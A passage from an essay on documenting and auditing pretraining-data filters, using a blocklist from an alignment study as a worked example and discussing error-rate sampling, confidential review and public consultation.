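If a filter rejected a retired dockworker's memories of a strike, he would need a different process, because he wants to be included. Desai and colleagues mention search tools for ROOTS and Dolma, but searching a finished corpus can't show whether a missing page was filtered out or never crawled. A developer would have to log each web address it removed and which filter removed it, and let people ask for a review.

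### A completed record for one blocklist

Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from a corpus to see whether a model trained on the rest would behave better. The table shows a selection record filled in from their paper.

| Part | What Tice and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how ordinary text about AI affects alignment, and to give their synthetic documents a blank canvas |
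| Intended public | Other researchers, who can use the models and data |
| Criterion | Text about AI, and text about intelligent non-humans in conflict with people |
| Reason for a broad filter | To be confident of removing most text about AI, even at the cost of removing other text |
| Alternatives | Filters with several stages, or trained classifiers, both left for future work |
| Test | 685 terms in nine categories. Any of 221 removes a document alone; the others work in combination |
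| Threshold | Catch all 230 labelled documents about misaligned AI or similar conflicts, and flag under 10% of the training data |
| Known errors | An admission that the filter is imprecise, with examples but no error rate |
| Removed | 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data |
| Repeated | Randomly chosen documents from the remaining text, to restore the original size |
| Added | No synthetic documents in the model that was only filtered |
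| Effects by group | The main subjects affected; blank for writers, dialects and communities |
| Who decided | "We", with no names or roles |
| Dissent | Blank |
| Comment before training | Blank |
| Date for review | Blank |
| Withdrawal or reconsideration | Blank |

This is a very full account by the standards of commercial developers, and its omissions matter less for a research model than they would for a product. Tice and colleagues also warn that a list like theirs probably wouldn't suit a commercial training run.

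The word "transformer" alone is enough for the filter to remove a document, so it may have removed pages about electrical substations. The filter also removes documents that contain both "robot" and "goals," which could exclude a report on a school robotics club. It removes any document that names OpenAI, whether the author admires the company or is complaining about it. One of the published examples is a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI, and another advises developers on kinds of AI they shouldn't build. Both fit the criterion, but a developer who wanted a model to know about responsible conduct might have kept them. The team used GPT-5.1 to examine flagged documents in a separate analysis, which could have supplied an error rate, but the description of the filter doesn't include one.

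Catching all 230 target documents can't show how much other text about AI got through the filter. If the documents were a random sample of relevant text, this result would put the share that the filter missed below about 1.3%, with 95% confidence. But the researchers found their labelled documents mainly by searching for science-fiction terms and looking through collections of writing on AI safety, and they designed the list to catch these 230.

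The paper's token count for midtraining also looks wrong. Removing 7.88% of 50 billion tokens leaves 46.06 billion, but the paper gives 46.6 billion. The same calculation works for pretraining, where removing 9.30% of 500 billion tokens leaves 453.5 billion, the paper's figure for unique text. Somebody may have dropped a zero from the midtraining figure, or the percentage may be of documents rather than tokens. The difference of 540 million tokens is slightly more than all the synthetic text used in midtraining for either of the two models with added documents. The discrepancy hardly affects the experiment's conclusions, but a record with the raw counts and their units would resolve it.

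### Auditing what a filter removed

The error rate is probably the most useful missing entry to add, and a developer could estimate it by having people read a random sample of the removed documents. If they read 300 and agree with every removal, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, because if 1% of all removals were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. If the readers find one wrongful removal, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

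The scoring step for the CuraWeb corpus removed about 11 billion documents. A sample of 300 with no mistakes would still be compatible with an error rate as high as one per cent, or about 110 million mistakes.

An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one language. Suppose 1% of the removed pages are in Welsh, half of those should have stayed, and the filter made no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 300 removed pages would contain about three Welsh pages, and 22% of such samples would contain no mistakes at all. A developer who drew one of those samples would correctly report that the error rate was below 1%, although half of the removed Welsh pages should have stayed.

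The solution is to draw a separate sample for each language or group. But a smaller set of removed pages needs a sample almost as large, so the developer needs about 300 removed Welsh pages to get the same assurance that about 300 removed English pages give.

If a reader takes two minutes to read a page and note a verdict, a sample of 300 pages takes 10 hours. Auditing the Apertus toxicity filter in its nine languages would take 90 hours, or 180 if a second person checked every page. The later Apertus quality filter covers 100 languages, so one sample in each would take 1,000 hours, or 2,000 with second readers. Those 2,000 hours are roughly a year's work for one person and would cost little compared with training a large model, though it may be hard to find two qualified readers for some of the languages. Each additional filter or dialect would add 10 hours per reader. Books would take longer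 to read, since the Harvard volumes average 367 pages.

Strict filters need a different calculation because they deliberately discard good text. The later Apertus filter keeps only the top-rated 10% of documents in each of its 100 languages, so readers would surely find pages worth keeping among the rest. If they wanted to keep 150 from a sample of 300 removed documents, the developer could estimate that between 44% and 56% of all removed documents were worth keeping, and then explain why it removed them anyway.

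These figures assume that the readers are right. If they miss half of the wrongful removals, finding none in a sample of 300 only shows that the rate is below about 2%. Readers also disagree about what counts as wrongful, so the record should give both verdicts rather than an average. Drawing the sample can be difficult too. A language filter rejects pages it fails to recognise, so an auditor can't rely on its labels to find rejected Scots pages.

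### Material too dangerous to publish

A developer that has to keep its search terms and removed text secret could let outside specialists read the terms and a sample of the text in confidence. It would then publish the error rate and the specialists' opinion along with the categories and counts. This too is a proposal, modelled on the FBI reappraisal.

The public would have to trust people whom the company had probably chosen and paid. Reviewers should at least draw their own random samples, because a company that supplied the samples itself, as the FBI did in 1946, could pick harmless ones. Companies will also be tempted to call embarrassing material hazardous.

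For a narrow category such as laboratory protocols, confidential review still seems worthwhile, because the realistic alternative is no outside review. Confidential review is a poor way to handle definitions of offensive speech, because a developer can publish those without helping anyone make a weapon. In both cases, the company should state in the public record that it has withheld something, give the reason, and set a date for reconsidering the decision.

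### Who comments, and for whom

If anyone may comment, an organised campaign can easily outnumber everyone else. A single petition supplied about 95% of the comments on the American immigration detention records. But some of the other commenters knew that researchers were already using such records, which the archivists had overlooked. This is a reason to accept comments from anyone and to judge them by their facts and arguments rather than by how many there are.

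It is often unclear who a commenter represents. The Wikimedia Foundation could explain how it interprets Wikipedia's licence, but Bommarito and colleagues note that it can't change the terms on its own, because the articles belong to many contributors. The owner of a support forum may want to keep crawlers out, while some of its members want people to learn from their experience. Developers could ask organisations who they speak for and how those people chose them, but they shouldn't make representation a condition for commenting, because the people a filter affects most may have no organisation.

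Consultation also takes up the time of the people it is supposed to help. If a dozen developers each asked the same small charity to review a list of slurs, the charity would face a lot of unpleasant, unpaid work. In archives, public money has helped with this problem. According to Jo and Gebru, two federal bodies paid for Mukurtu, the platform on which Indigenous communities manage their own material. Developers could likewise pay groups for advice and share it with each other, so that each group had to give it only once.

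Sharing would need a joint body, which could develop the same power imbalances as library consortia. Payment can make advisers reluctant to criticise. A developer can also use a consultation as cover for a decision it has already made, so the record should show what the consultation changed. If a community declines to help, the developer should not treat its silence as approval.

### Cost and empty forms

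A small open project has few people to write records, and outsiders get most of the benefit from them. The failed Apertus run is a good reason to keep a complete list of datasets, but that list doesn't require public reasons or a comment period. A sensible compromise would be a short entry for every filter, giving the rule, threshold, count and a one-sentence explanation. Developers would write the full record only for decisions that target a viewpoint, a group or a value, or that remove a large share of the text. They might be tempted to classify contentious choices as technical, so the short entries should be public and outsiders should be able to ask for more.

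Longer forms can also produce more stock phrases. The archivists who wrote "little or no research value" were filling in a required assessment, and people might soon write "none" in a box for dissent. A partial remedy is to ask for things that could turn out to be false, such as a count, a rejected alternative with its measured result, or an example of a page the filter shouldn't have removed. A company could still choose a flattering example, so an outsider should pick a few entries each year and try to reproduce them from the stored data. Some errors can be found without the data. Readers can find the mismatch in Tice and colleagues' midtraining figures with simple arithmetic, because the paper gives both the percentage and the total.
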